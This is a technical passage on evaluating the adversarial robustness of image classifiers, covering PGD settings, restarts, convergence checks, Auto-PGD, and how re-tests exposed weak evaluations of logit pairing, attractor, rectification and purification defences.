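A total step length of 2ε is enough to reach every permitted image, but it doesn't guarantee that the attack will find the right one. The gradient is informative only near the current image. The best direction for a pixel may reverse as other pixels change, and later steps then have to undo earlier ones. A single step of 2ε has the same total length, but it uses the gradient only once, so it can't correct for these reversals.

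Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much a short attack can miss. They fitted 42 pretrained image networks with a simple classifier each for 100 ImageNet classes, then attacked 994 images with 10 steps of PGD and again with 200, at an ℓ2 budget of ε = 0.25. For both counts they used two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10, with five restarts each. Ten steps of ε/4 total 2.5ε, enough to cross the allowed region.

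ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct answers under a 10-step attack but only 8.4% under a 200-step attack, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 points. Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points, and the 10-step score didn't predict which ones (its rank correlation with the size of the drop was −0.006). A reader therefore can't correct a weak evaluation by subtracting a fixed number of points. These were ordinary pretrained networks tested on ImageNet, so the sizes of the drops don't carry over to MNIST or CIFAR10.

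A fixed step size can also make the attack cycle through the same images. Suppose ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale, and the loss is highest when a certain pixel is 5 levels above its original value. Starting from 0, the pixel's perturbation moves to 2, 4 and 6. At 6 the gradient points back down, so the perturbation returns to 4 and keeps alternating between 4 and 6. Once the whole image returns to an earlier state, plain PGD repeats the same steps from then on, because each new image depends only on the current one.

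Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, turned this into a stopping rule. Their program stores a short hash of every perturbation it visits and stops when a hash repeats or the classifier makes a mistake. This gives exactly the same robust accuracy as the full run, and it reduced computation by up to 96% on some adversarially trained networks. The reduction was larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR100, a 100-class dataset similar to CIFAR10.

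A cycle proves that more steps won't help from that starting point with that step size, but the image may still be vulnerable to an attack with different settings. In the example above, steps of size 1 would have reached the peak at 5. The rule applies only if the classifier always returns the same gradient for a given input, so it can't be used on defences that add randomness.

Most successful attacks finish early. Doldo and colleagues found that an attack on an undefended ImageNet network at ε = 4/255 needed a median of three steps of size ε/4. But they also found a few images that withstood thousands of steps. If an attack stops before it would have succeeded on such images, the measured robust accuracy is too high.

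Another way to save computation is to do less of it in each step. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, attacked a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR10 and measured how much the values inside each layer changed between steps. The changes became small after a few steps, especially in an adversarially trained network. Their attack therefore recomputes a layer only where its input has changed by more than a set threshold, and reuses the old result elsewhere. They report that it matches or exceeds the success rates of existing attacks with less computation, on both images and graph data.

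Hou and colleagues also prove that the best possible schedule of this kind is at least as strong as the best schedule that only stops early. The proof doesn't show that their threshold finds such a schedule. Reused results are approximations, so anyone who measures robust accuracy this way should classify the final images with the full network.

### What more steps and restarts did to two robust networks

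Mądry and colleagues' white-box results show how much these settings matter on networks that are actually hard to attack. In the table, "C&W loss" means PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss function.

| Dataset and attack | Iteration count | Restarts | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| MNIST, PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| MNIST, PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| MNIST, PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
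| MNIST, PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |
| MNIST, targeted PGD | 40 | 1 | 92.7% |
| MNIST, C&W loss | 40 | 1 | 94.0% |
| CIFAR10, FGSM | 1 | – | 56.1% |
| CIFAR10, PGD | 7 | none listed | 50.0% |
| CIFAR10, PGD | 20 | none listed | 45.8% |
| CIFAR10, C&W loss | 30 | none listed | 46.8% |

On MNIST, increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100 lowered robust accuracy by 1.4 points. Increasing the number of 40-step runs from 1 to 20 lowered it by 2.8 points, but took eight times as much computation as the single 100-step run. Both changes together lowered it by 3.9 points, from 93.2% to 89.3%. The share of images on which the network failed therefore rose from 6.8% to 10.7%, an increase of more than half.

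On CIFAR10, increasing the attack from 7 to 20 steps lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. A narrower network trained in the same way fell from 47.1% to 43.7%. The seven-step attack was also the one used in training, and Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with the training attack tends to overestimate robustness. The extra steps made little difference to an undefended network, which scored 4.1% under 7 steps and 3.5% under 20.

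Mądry and colleagues write that other settings didn't lower the CIFAR10 figure significantly. They don't list any longer runs or restarts, so a reader can't tell how thoroughly they searched. The C&W row shows that attacks using different losses can't be ranked by step count, since 30 steps with the C&W loss found fewer errors than 20 steps with the ordinary loss.

### Why a robust MNIST network can need more restarts

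The single-pixel thresholds in the first layer of the robust MNIST network may explain why restarts helped there. Each threshold computes max(0, ax − b) for a pixel value x, with constants a and b. Below the threshold, the output stays at 0 when the pixel changes slightly, so the gradient for that pixel is exactly zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it leaves the pixel unchanged however many steps it takes.

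Suppose the lowest threshold is 0.2 and a blank pixel gets a random offset between −0.3 and 0.3. The pixel has a 1 in 6 chance of starting above the threshold. Otherwise, the attack can't move it during that run. Each restart draws a new offset, so over 20 restarts the pixel has a 97% chance of being movable at least once. If an attack needs three such pixels to be movable in the same run, the chance is 1 in 216 per run and only about 9% over 20 restarts.

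This connection is a plausible inference, but Mądry and colleagues don't make it. They do report that 20 runs from different starting points ended with similar losses, especially on CIFAR10. They also ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on five images from each dataset and found no run that ended with a far higher loss than the others. A second run is less useful if it usually does about as well as the first.

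Restarts can still help when runs reach similar losses. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10 ≈ 2.30 means the correct label has a probability below 0.1, so some other label must have a higher one. A loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 means the correct label has a probability above 0.5, so the classifier must predict it. Between those values the prediction can be right or wrong, and a run that reaches a slightly higher loss may be enough to change it.

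### Auto-PGD: letting the attack adjust its own steps

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed some of PGD's overestimates of robustness to its fixed step size. Their alternative, Auto-PGD, requires the researcher to choose only the number of iterations. They also combined it with other attacks to form AutoAttack, which they used to re-test dozens of published defences.

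Auto-PGD begins with α = 2ε, so a pixel can cross its whole range in one step. Each iteration first makes an ordinary PGD step and then mixes it with the previous movement:

$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \alpha^k\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y)\right)\right)$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\right)$$

The last term, called momentum, reduces the back-and-forth movement of plain PGD. If a pixel has just moved up and the gradient step now moves it down, momentum makes it move down less.

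At certain checkpoints the algorithm decides whether to halve the step size. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each gap after that is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The step size is halved if either of these is true:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint, this means 16 or fewer out of 22.
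- The algorithm kept the step size at the last checkpoint, and the best loss hasn't improved since.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best image it has found so far and continues from there. It explores the allowed region with long steps, then refines the most promising image with short ones. If the step size halves at each of the first seven checkpoints, it shrinks from 2ε to ε/64.

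Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR10 networks, using 1,000 test images. Both attacks used momentum. They ran the fixed-step attack for 1,000 iterations at each of seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε, and ran Auto-PGD separately for 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss at every iteration count and almost always a lower robust accuracy. The fixed-step runs levelled off early at worse values, whatever the step size.

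With more iterations, Auto-PGD increased the loss more slowly but reached a higher final loss, because it explored for longer. Stopping a 1,000-iteration run at iteration 100 therefore doesn't give the same result as a 100-iteration run, so checking whether 100 iterations are enough requires a separate 100-iteration run.

Auto-PGD's advantage over fixed-step PGD is modest on average. With the ordinary loss, it beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 defended networks. Mean robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the best single fixed-step version, which used momentum and α = ε/4. Doldo and colleagues, however, report that Auto-PGD often does no better than plain PGD, and sometimes does worse. The choice of networks could easily account for the disagreement, since the average gap is under one percentage point. A fixed step size is defensible if the researcher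 has tried several.

### Checking for convergence, in order

A sensible first run has 100 steps of size ε/4, for a total step length of 25ε. The step size is then 2/255 on CIFAR10 at ε = 8/255 and 0.075 on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Carlini and colleagues note that the number of iterations needed is generally proportional to ε and inversely proportional to the step size. For CIFAR10 at ε = 8/255 with steps of 1/255, they expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations.

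Convergence can be checked by doubling the iteration count T while keeping the images, starting points and step size α the same. The step size has to stay fixed because halving α while doubling T would leave the total step length unchanged. If the attack-success rate rises, the attack hadn't converged, and the count should be doubled again. Carlini and colleagues mention a case that took a million iterations, and they point out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. If the success rate doesn't rise, that is only weak evidence of convergence, since an attack stuck in a cycle can give the same result.

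One way to check for convergence is to plot the attack-success rate against the number of iterations. A single long run of PGD is enough if the program records the first step at which each image fools the classifier. The curve should rise and then flatten. If it's still rising at the end, the attack needs more steps. If PGD with many steps succeeds less often than FGSM, the code probably contains a mistake, or the step size is too large. The measured rate also depends on how the library counts successes. According to Doldo and colleagues, the standard PGD implementations in the Foolbox, CleverHans and ART libraries don't check for success along the way, so in a 100-step run, an image that fooled the classifier at step 30 but not at step 100 counts as a failure.

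The average loss is a poor substitute for this curve. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded 20-step attacks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of clothing, using steps of 0.25ε for a total length of 5ε. The attacks targeted one small network architecture trained in three ways: normally, against attacks at ε = 0.1, and against attacks at ε = 0.2. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves but differed more clearly in the step at which each image was first misclassified.

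Durgule claims more than his data support. He contrasts the two networks' similar loss curves with their robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%, but he measured those accuracies at ε = 0.2 and the curves at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.1 the networks scored 72.98% and 75.26%, so we would expect similar curves. He also took the loss levelling off before step 20 as a sign that 20 steps were enough, but the loss levels off when an attack is stuck too.

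The next check is to vary the step size, for example over ε/10, ε/4, ε and 2ε, with enough iterations that even the smallest step size times the number of iterations is well above 2ε. If smaller steps find more errors, the original ones were overshooting. It is more worrying if steps of 2ε work best, because Croce and Hein found that this happened mainly on networks with gradient masking. When the loss is bumpy close to the image, very long steps jump over the bumps where short ones get stuck.

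After the step size is settled, the next step is to add restarts and keep the best result for each image. If a single run succeeds on an image with probability q, then all r runs fail with probability $(1-q)^r$. Carlini and colleagues describe 10 or more random starting points as effective. Ten runs have a 95% chance of at least one success only if q is at least 0.26, while an image with q = 0.001 needs about 3,000 runs for the same chance. If robust accuracy keeps dropping as restarts are added, such hard-to-attack images exist and the measured accuracy is still too high.

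The attack-success rate should never fall as ε grows. If it does, the network may have overfitted to one perturbation budget, but a more ordinary explanation is the attack settings. Forty steps of 0.01 total 1.3ε at ε = 0.3 but only 0.8ε at ε = 0.5, so with a fixed step size α, the distance the attack can cover shrinks relative to ε as ε grows. Setting α as a fraction of ε avoids this.

A final check is to make ε very large and confirm that accuracy drops to the level of guessing. At ε = 0.5, every image can be turned into the same solid grey square, which limits robust accuracy to about 10%. A PGD result of 40% therefore means that the attack has missed adversarial examples that exist. Possible causes include mixed-up pixel scales, steps in the wrong direction, and vanished gradients.

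Croce and Hein show how the gradient can vanish. The ordinary loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. As p approaches 1, every term in the gradient of this loss approaches 0, and a computer eventually rounds it to exactly 0. On one defended CIFAR10 network, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD made no progress. When they divided the network's raw scores by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted label, robust accuracy under the same 100-step attack fell sharply. More iterations wouldn't have helped, because PGD doesn't change a pixel whose gradient is zero.

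When there are many networks to test, running all of them for hundreds of steps gets expensive. The 200-step attacks of Huang and colleagues took 41 GPU-hours (hours of computing on a graphics processor), against about 2 for the 10-step attacks. They looked for a quantity in the short run that would show which networks need the long one. For each image, they measured how far an attack narrowed the gap between the score of the correct label and that of its closest rival. Their "drift" is

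$$\rho = \frac{D_{\mathrm{PGD}} - D_{\mathrm{FGSM}}}{L_p},$$

where the two D's are the amounts by which PGD and a single step narrowed the gap, and $L_p$ is the amount that a linear approximation predicts. A large ρ means that the iterative attack was already finding much that a single step had missed. The median drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the loss of accuracy between 10 and 200 steps. Picking the 11 networks with the highest drift caught 11 of the 17 that went on to lose at least 20 points, and picking by ten-step score caught 5. Drift can decide which network to test first, but only the long attack gives a robust accuracy worth reporting.

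### Logit pairing, a defence that looked strong under short attacks

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed to train a network so that its logits, the raw scores it gives each class, barely change under attack. For each training image x they computed an attacked version x + δ* and minimised

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(f(\theta, x),\ f(\theta, x+\delta^*)\big),$$

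where f gives the logits, D measures how different they are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They also proposed cheaper variants that need no attacked images. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of different unattacked images similar, and logit squeezing keeps all logits small. On ImageNet, under targeted attacks at ε = 16/255, they claimed an accuracy of 27.9% for adversarial logit pairing, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

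Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, downloaded the released network and its test code. The code ran 20 steps of PGD by default, and raising that to 100 lowered the accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own PGD attack, which ran for up to 1,000 steps. It reduced accuracy to 0.6% and reached its target label on 98.6% of the images. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

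Their plots show why 20 steps weren't enough. Around some images, the loss of the defended network was lower and bumpier than that of an undefended one. PGD needed more steps to reach a high loss but still reached it, so the training had slowed the attack without removing the errors. Doubling the number of iterations would have quickly exposed the problem.

Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues privately that the published 27.9% came from other, unreleased networks. The 0.6% result therefore shows that the released network isn't robust, but it leaves the published figure untested.

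Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) ran a wider set of tests in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, with 1,000 images per dataset. They used the usual budget of 0.3 for MNIST, but 16/255 for CIFAR10, twice the usual value. They searched over step sizes and iteration counts, then added restarts.

- On MNIST, the default attack had 40 steps of 0.01 (1.3ε). The stronger one had 200 steps of about 0.2 (131ε) and up to 10,000 restarts.
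- On CIFAR10, the default attack had 10 steps of 2/255 (1.25ε). The stronger one had 400 steps of 4/255 (100ε) and up to 100 restarts.

| Robust accuracy in Mosbach and colleagues | Default attack | Stronger attack, one run | Stronger attack, all restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
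| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| MNIST, both together | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR10, adversarial logit pairing | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR10, both together | 19.0% | 8.1% | 6.4% |

Logit squeezing's accuracy under attack on MNIST fell from 70.6% to 5.0%. A better step size and iteration count lowered it by 32 points, and restarts lowered it by another 34. Neither change alone would have shown the full drop. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an error. The same changes to the attack lowered the accuracy of adversarial training by about 7 points.

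On CIFAR10, logit squeezing scored 27.0% under the default attack and adversarial training scored 16.0%, but adversarial training scored higher under the strongest attack. An attack with the same settings can be weaker against one defence than another, so using the same settings throughout doesn't make a comparison fair.

Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient by testing random changes. It uses less information than PGD and should do worse, yet against logit squeezing on MNIST it left 54.1% accuracy, compared with 70.6% under default PGD. Carlini and colleagues treat this kind of result as strong evidence of gradient masking. But SPSA also beat default PGD on the adversarially trained MNIST network, where masking is a less likely explanation. Accuracy there was 92.9% under SPSA and 95.2% under default PGD. The default attack was too weak, and tuned PGD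 beat SPSA in both cases.

Adversarial logit pairing held up much better on MNIST than the ImageNet result would suggest. In their text, Mosbach and colleagues report a gain of 1.7 points over adversarial training alone, but their figures for the version without adversarial training, 88.9% against 88.0%, give only 0.9. With 1,000 images, a gap that small could be chance. On CIFAR10, logit pairing was about 4 points ahead, and the researchers left open whether this reflected real robustness or a loss surface that still made their attack fail. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, another network released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

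## Calculating attack-success and recovery-success rates

Logit pairing changes only a network's training, so robust accuracy is enough to judge it. Papers on defences that detect attacked images and restore their labels report several rates, each with its own denominator. A defence can have a recovery rate of 100% whether it restored two labels or thousands.

*Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* (Zhang, Chang and Lee, 2020) tests a defence of this kind against 18 attacks on MNIST and CIFAR10. It reports attack success, detection and recovery separately, so readers can follow the images from the attack to their final labels.

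### How the attractor defence works

Zhang and colleagues combine an ordinary classifier with a watermark decoder, a network that checks an image for hidden messages. The decoder scores the image for each of ten messages, one per class. The defence adds these scores to the classifier's ten scores, normalises the sums and predicts the class with the highest total.

On an unattacked image, the classifier's scores are much larger than the decoder's, so the decoder rarely affects the label. Adding the decoder lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 98.9% on MNIST and from 90.1% to 90.0% on CIFAR10. But the decoder's scores change much faster when pixels change, so its gradient is larger. An attack that follows the combined gradient therefore mostly changes the decoder's scores and drifts toward a nearby watermarked image, which Zhang and colleagues call an attractor.

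Suppose an untargeted attack tries to remove the label "3". The quickest way to lower the total for "3" is to lower the decoder's score for it, so that score ends up unusually low. The detector flags an image if its highest decoder score is unusually high, its lowest is unusually low, or the ten scores are unusually spread out. The recovery step then outputs the class with the lowest decoder score, because the attack was probably trying to remove that label. If the scores suggest a targeted attack instead, the recovery step ignores the decoder and outputs the classifier's top class.

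### What each rate counts

| Rate | Images counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, a | Those on which the attack reaches its goal | All attacked images |
| Detection, d | Those that the detector flags | Successful attacks |
| Recovery, r | Those that get their correct label back | Successful attacks that the detector flags |
| Overall attack success, a(1 − d) | Successful attacks that the detector misses | All attacked images |

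PGD fooled the undefended classifier every time on both datasets. Against the defended classifier, it succeeded on 6.9% of the MNIST images and 94.6% of the CIFAR10 images, and the recovery step restored the label in all of those cases. On MNIST, then, the attractors stopped most attacks by misdirecting them, while on CIFAR10 the defense relied almost entirely on detection and recovery.

The detection rate also depends on how many false alarms the researcher accepts. Zhang and colleagues set their thresholds so that the detector flagged 5% of clean images. When they lowered this to 0.5%, the detection rate for an iterative attack with momentum on CIFAR10 fell from 91.7% to 86.3%.

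Detection and recovery rates are also imprecise when few attacks succeed. A universal perturbation is a single change meant to fool the classifier on most images. On MNIST it had an attack-success rate of 0.3%, with 66.7% detection and 100% recovery. If Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000 images, the perturbation caused three errors. The detector flagged two of them, and the recovery step corrected both. With only two cases, the 95% confidence interval for the recovery rate extends down to 16%.

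They write only that they used the test dataset, which has 10,000 images. If they used all 10,000, there would be roughly 30 errors and 20 restored labels, and the lower end would rise to 83%. Their result for JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels completely, can't come from exactly 1,000 images. Its 5.3% success rate on MNIST would mean 53 successes, and no whole number of detections out of 53 gives the reported detection rate of 89.2%, since 47 gives 88.7% and 48 gives 90.6%. This doesn't settle the sample size for the universal perturbation, which they could have made clear by printing the counts beside the percentages.

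Zhang and colleagues also seem to have left out from these rates the images that the model already got wrong. Their MNIST model misclassifies 1.1% of clean images, yet one untargeted attack has a success rate of only 0.1%. If existing errors counted as successes, the rate would almost certainly be higher.

### The share of images that end with the correct label

For an untargeted attack, the three basic rates combine into an end-to-end rate. An image can end with its correct label in two ways. Either the attack fails, which happens for a share 1 − a of the images, or it succeeds and the defence both flags the image and restores the label, which happens for a share a·d·r. The end-to-end rate is therefore

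$$E = (1-a) + a \cdot d \cdot r.$$

The remaining images end with a wrong label. The detector misses a share a(1 − d), and the recovery step gives another wrong label to a share a·d(1 − r). The overall attack-success rate includes only the images the detector misses.

| Untargeted attack in Zhang and colleagues | a | d | r | Overall attack success | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 6.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
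| MNIST, universal perturbation | 0.3% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| MNIST, OptMargin | 96.4% | 87.8% | 100.0% | 11.8% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR10, PGD | 94.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR10, universal perturbation | 87.0% | 94.4% | 10.9% | 4.9% | 22.0% |
| CIFAR10, momentum attack | 100.0% | 91.7% | 98.1% | 8.3% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR10, SPSA | 77.7% | 100.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% | 85.2% |

The last column applies the formula to their rates. OptMargin looks for adversarial images that stay misclassified after further small changes.

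The universal perturbation on CIFAR10 shows that the overall attack-success rate can be misleading. The attack succeeds on 870 of 1,000 images. The detector flags about 821 of those and misses 49. The recovery step restores the correct label for only about 90 of the flagged images and gives the other 732 another wrong label. The 4.9% of images that the detector misses is the right measure of the damage if the system can reject every flagged image, but if it has to label every image, 78% of its labels are wrong.

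Multiplying the rates doesn't require the three events to be independent, because each rate covers only the images left by the one before. The formula does make other assumptions:

- The model labelled every image correctly before the attack, or the researcher counted existing errors as successes.
- All three rates come from the same images and the same thresholds.
- Images on which the attack failed keep their correct label until the end.

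Zhang and colleagues measured detection only on successful attacks, so their rates can't be used to confirm the last assumption. A failed attack also changes the decoder's scores, so the detector may flag the image and the recovery step may then change a correct label to a wrong one. If failed universal perturbations had the same detection and recovery rates as successful ones, E would fall from 22% to 11%.

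For targeted attacks, the formula can greatly overstate the end-to-end rate, because 1 − a is no longer the share of correct labels. A targeted attack that aims for "dog" and produces "horse" counts as a failure, although the label is still wrong. On CIFAR10, a targeted attack that takes a single step toward the class the model considers least likely had an attack-success rate of 5.4%, with 98.1% detection and 30.2% recovery, so the formula gives 96%. But FGSM, which also takes a single step with the same ε, fooled the model on 53.5% of the images, so many of the "failed" targeted attacks probably caused some other error. From the published rates, we can tell only that the true end-to-end rate is between 1.6% and 96%.

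The problem disappears when the targeted attack succeeds on every image. The targeted momentum attack did this on CIFAR10, where the detection rate was 89.6% and the recovery rate was 22.7%. Overall attack success was 10.4%, but only 20.3% of the images ended with their correct label.

### How ε and the iteration count affect recovery

The attack's settings affect the recovery rate as well as the attack-success rate. A minimum-distortion attack stops just past the decision boundary, the border between two labels, so a small change can bring the image back. PGD usually moves the image further past the boundary. Suppose an MNIST image needs a change of 0.10 to every pixel before the classifier mislabels it, and the attack has an ε of 0.3. If the attack uses the whole budget, the image ends up 0.20 past the boundary. With more iterations, the attack can get closer to that distance, unless the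 code stops at the first error.

The attractor results partly fit this explanation. For targeted attacks, the recovery step relies on the original classifier, so it should work only if the attack has barely changed that classifier's scores. On CIFAR10, it restored 97.8% of the flagged Carlini–Wagner images but only 22.7% of those from the targeted momentum attack. However, the recovery rate was only 61.6% for an attack that uses the L-BFGS optimiser and, like Carlini–Wagner, minimises the change to the image.

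For untargeted attacks, the effect may even be reversed. The recovery step selects the lowest decoder score, and an attack that pushes the image further should make that score stand out more. This would explain why PGD images, which can use the whole perturbation budget, had a recovery rate of 100%.

In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) built a recovery method on the idea that attacked images lie close to the boundary. They attack the image again to remove its wrong label, and answer with the first new label that appears. For each combination of dataset and attack, they collected 1,000 images that the classifier had labelled correctly and on which the attack had succeeded. They also assumed that a detector had already flagged every image. These choices set a and d to 100% in the formula above, so the experiment measures only r.

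The table gives their results with FGSM as the second attack. Sizes are average ℓ2 lengths. LocalSearch and HopSkipJump are black-box attacks, which don't use the model's gradients.

| First attack | MNIST recovery | First attack's size | Second attack's size | CIFAR10 recovery | First attack's size | Second attack's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9% | 4.34 | 0.006 | 99.2% | 1.14 | 0.006 |
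| BIM | 99.9% | 2.49 | 0.017 | 100.0% | 0.27 | 0.003 |
| DeepFool | 97.8% | 1.80 | 0.211 | 100.0% | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100.0% | 1.40 | 0.002 | 100.0% | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| JSMA | 99.3% | 2.96 | 0.010 | 99.4% | 0.72 | 0.008 |
| LocalSearch | 93.8% | 7.15 | 0.154 | 91.1% | 5.76 | 0.035 |
| HopSkipJump | 100.0% | 1.59 | 0.001 | 100.0% | 0.47 | 0.003 |

On ImageNet, recovery ranged from 92.6% for FGSM to 99.9% for DeepFool and JSMA.

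Recovery seems to depend more on how far an image is past the boundary than on the total size of the change. On MNIST, FGSM made much larger changes than DeepFool, but its images needed a far smaller second attack and recovered more often. LocalSearch images needed fairly large second attacks and had the lowest recovery rates on both datasets.

These results are weak evidence about PGD at a fixed ε of 0.3 or 8/255. Morimoto and colleagues ran the first attacks with Foolbox's default settings. Their second FGSM attack, which they also describe as using defaults, tries up to 1,000 perturbation sizes and stops at the first one that changes the label. If the first FGSM attack worked the same way, it was in effect a minimum-distortion attack. The tiny perturbations in the second attacks also suggest this, since a full first step of 0.3 would have left many images well past the decision boundary.

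Their targeted attacks come closer to testing images far past the boundary. They chose target labels by their rank in the classifier's output for the original image, where the correct label ranked first. With FGSM, recovery was 99.0% on MNIST and 95.7% on CIFAR10 when the target was the second-ranked label, 29.9% and 27.0% for the third, and 17.2% and 12.2% for the fifth. With BIM, which took smaller steps and needed much smaller changes, recovery stayed above 85% on both datasets even for the fifth-ranked label.

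Morimoto and colleagues offer two explanations. The second attack may stop in the region of a third class that lies between the wrong label and the correct one, or the gradient may point in the wrong direction.

Some of the FGSM perturbations were also very large. For the fifth-ranked label on MNIST, their average L2 norm was 12.6, equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.45. A change of 0.5 per pixel is enough to turn any image solid grey, so some of the attacked images may no longer have had a readable label to restore.

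Adding a real detector lowers the end-to-end rate. In a separate experiment with different classifiers, Morimoto and colleagues used a detector that measures how easily a further attack changes an image's label. In one version on CIFAR10, it flagged 81.2% of the FGSM images. Of those, 78% ended with their correct label, which is 63.2% of all the FGSM images. The detector also wrongly flagged 13.4% of clean images. The method keeps changing a flagged image until its label changes, so a correctly classified clean image that is flagged gets a wrong label. Morimoto and colleagues call this a limitation inherent in the design.

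The paper also acknowledges that recovery remains difficult for targeted attacks on low-ranked labels and for black-box attacks that end far from the boundary. It doesn't test an attacker who knows about the second attack. Such an attacker could push images further past the boundary, or into a region where the way back leads through a third class.

### When the attacker knows about the recovery step

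Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who sees the label after recovery and tries to make that label wrong. PGD then succeeded on 0.0% of the MNIST images and 6.3% of the CIFAR10 images, and the targeted momentum attack succeeded on 1.0% and 27.6%. Against adversarially trained networks, PGD succeeded on 90.3% of the MNIST images and 100.0% of the CIFAR10 images. That MNIST network was a weak baseline, since the one trained by Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy at the same ε.

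On CIFAR10, the universal perturbation's success rate against the recovered label was only 28.1%. This is strange because the earlier rates imply that 78% of the final labels were wrong even when the attack ignored the recovery step. An attacker who sees the final label could match that 78% by reusing the earlier images. Either Zhang and colleagues counted success differently in the two tests, or their better-informed attack was weaker than the original. Comparing the two sets of rates therefore doesn't measure how much the attacker gained from the extra knowledge.

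The attacker in this test also had less than full white-box access, being able to use the combined model's gradients but not take the model apart. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who removed the attractors would face something close to an undefended classifier. They respond by training the classifier and decoder as a single network whose parts are hard to separate. They suspect that an attacker could get around this too, but didn't know of an attack that does. They also concede that an attacker could bypass the attractors by preparing images on a substitute model. A defence that depends on hiding its structure conflicts with Kerckhoffs' principle, which white-box tests are supposed to follow.

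Zhang and colleagues made the defence much less effective with a simple change to PGD, averaging the gradient over earlier steps and restarting the attack until it fooled the model. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the detector missed 17.6% of these attacks on MNIST and 22.5% on CIFAR10. Ordinary PGD's overall success rates at the same false-alarm rate were 0.0% and 0.1%. When they also averaged gradients over nearby images and attacked the version with the hidden decoder, the detector missed 39.2% and 46.2%. None of these attacks used the detector or the recovery step.

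### Re-testing purification defences

A purification defence alters every image before classifying it, to try to remove any attack. It needs no detector, and robust accuracy already measures the end-to-end result. But altering an image may also turn a correct prediction into an error.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defences that run extra computations for each image they classify. Seven of them purify the image. The table compares the robust accuracy of these seven on CIFAR10 at ε = 8/255 with that of the same classifier without purification.

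| What the defence does to the image | Originally reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes noise with an energy-based model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Minimises a self-supervised loss | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Takes one gradient step on a learned objective | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Minimises a contrastive loss | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Lowers the score of an attack detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
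| Raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises the classifier's confidence | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

Three of the seven defences did worse than the classifier alone, and a fourth made no difference. The energy-based defence restored a third of the labels, although its original test had suggested it would restore more than two thirds.

Many of the original tests attacked only the classifier and then passed the resulting images through the defence. Croce and colleagues attacked the whole defence where they could. If a purification step had no usable gradient, they used a simple approximation of the step to compute one, a technique called BPDA. If the defence used randomness, they averaged the gradient over several runs, which is called expectation over transformation (EoT).

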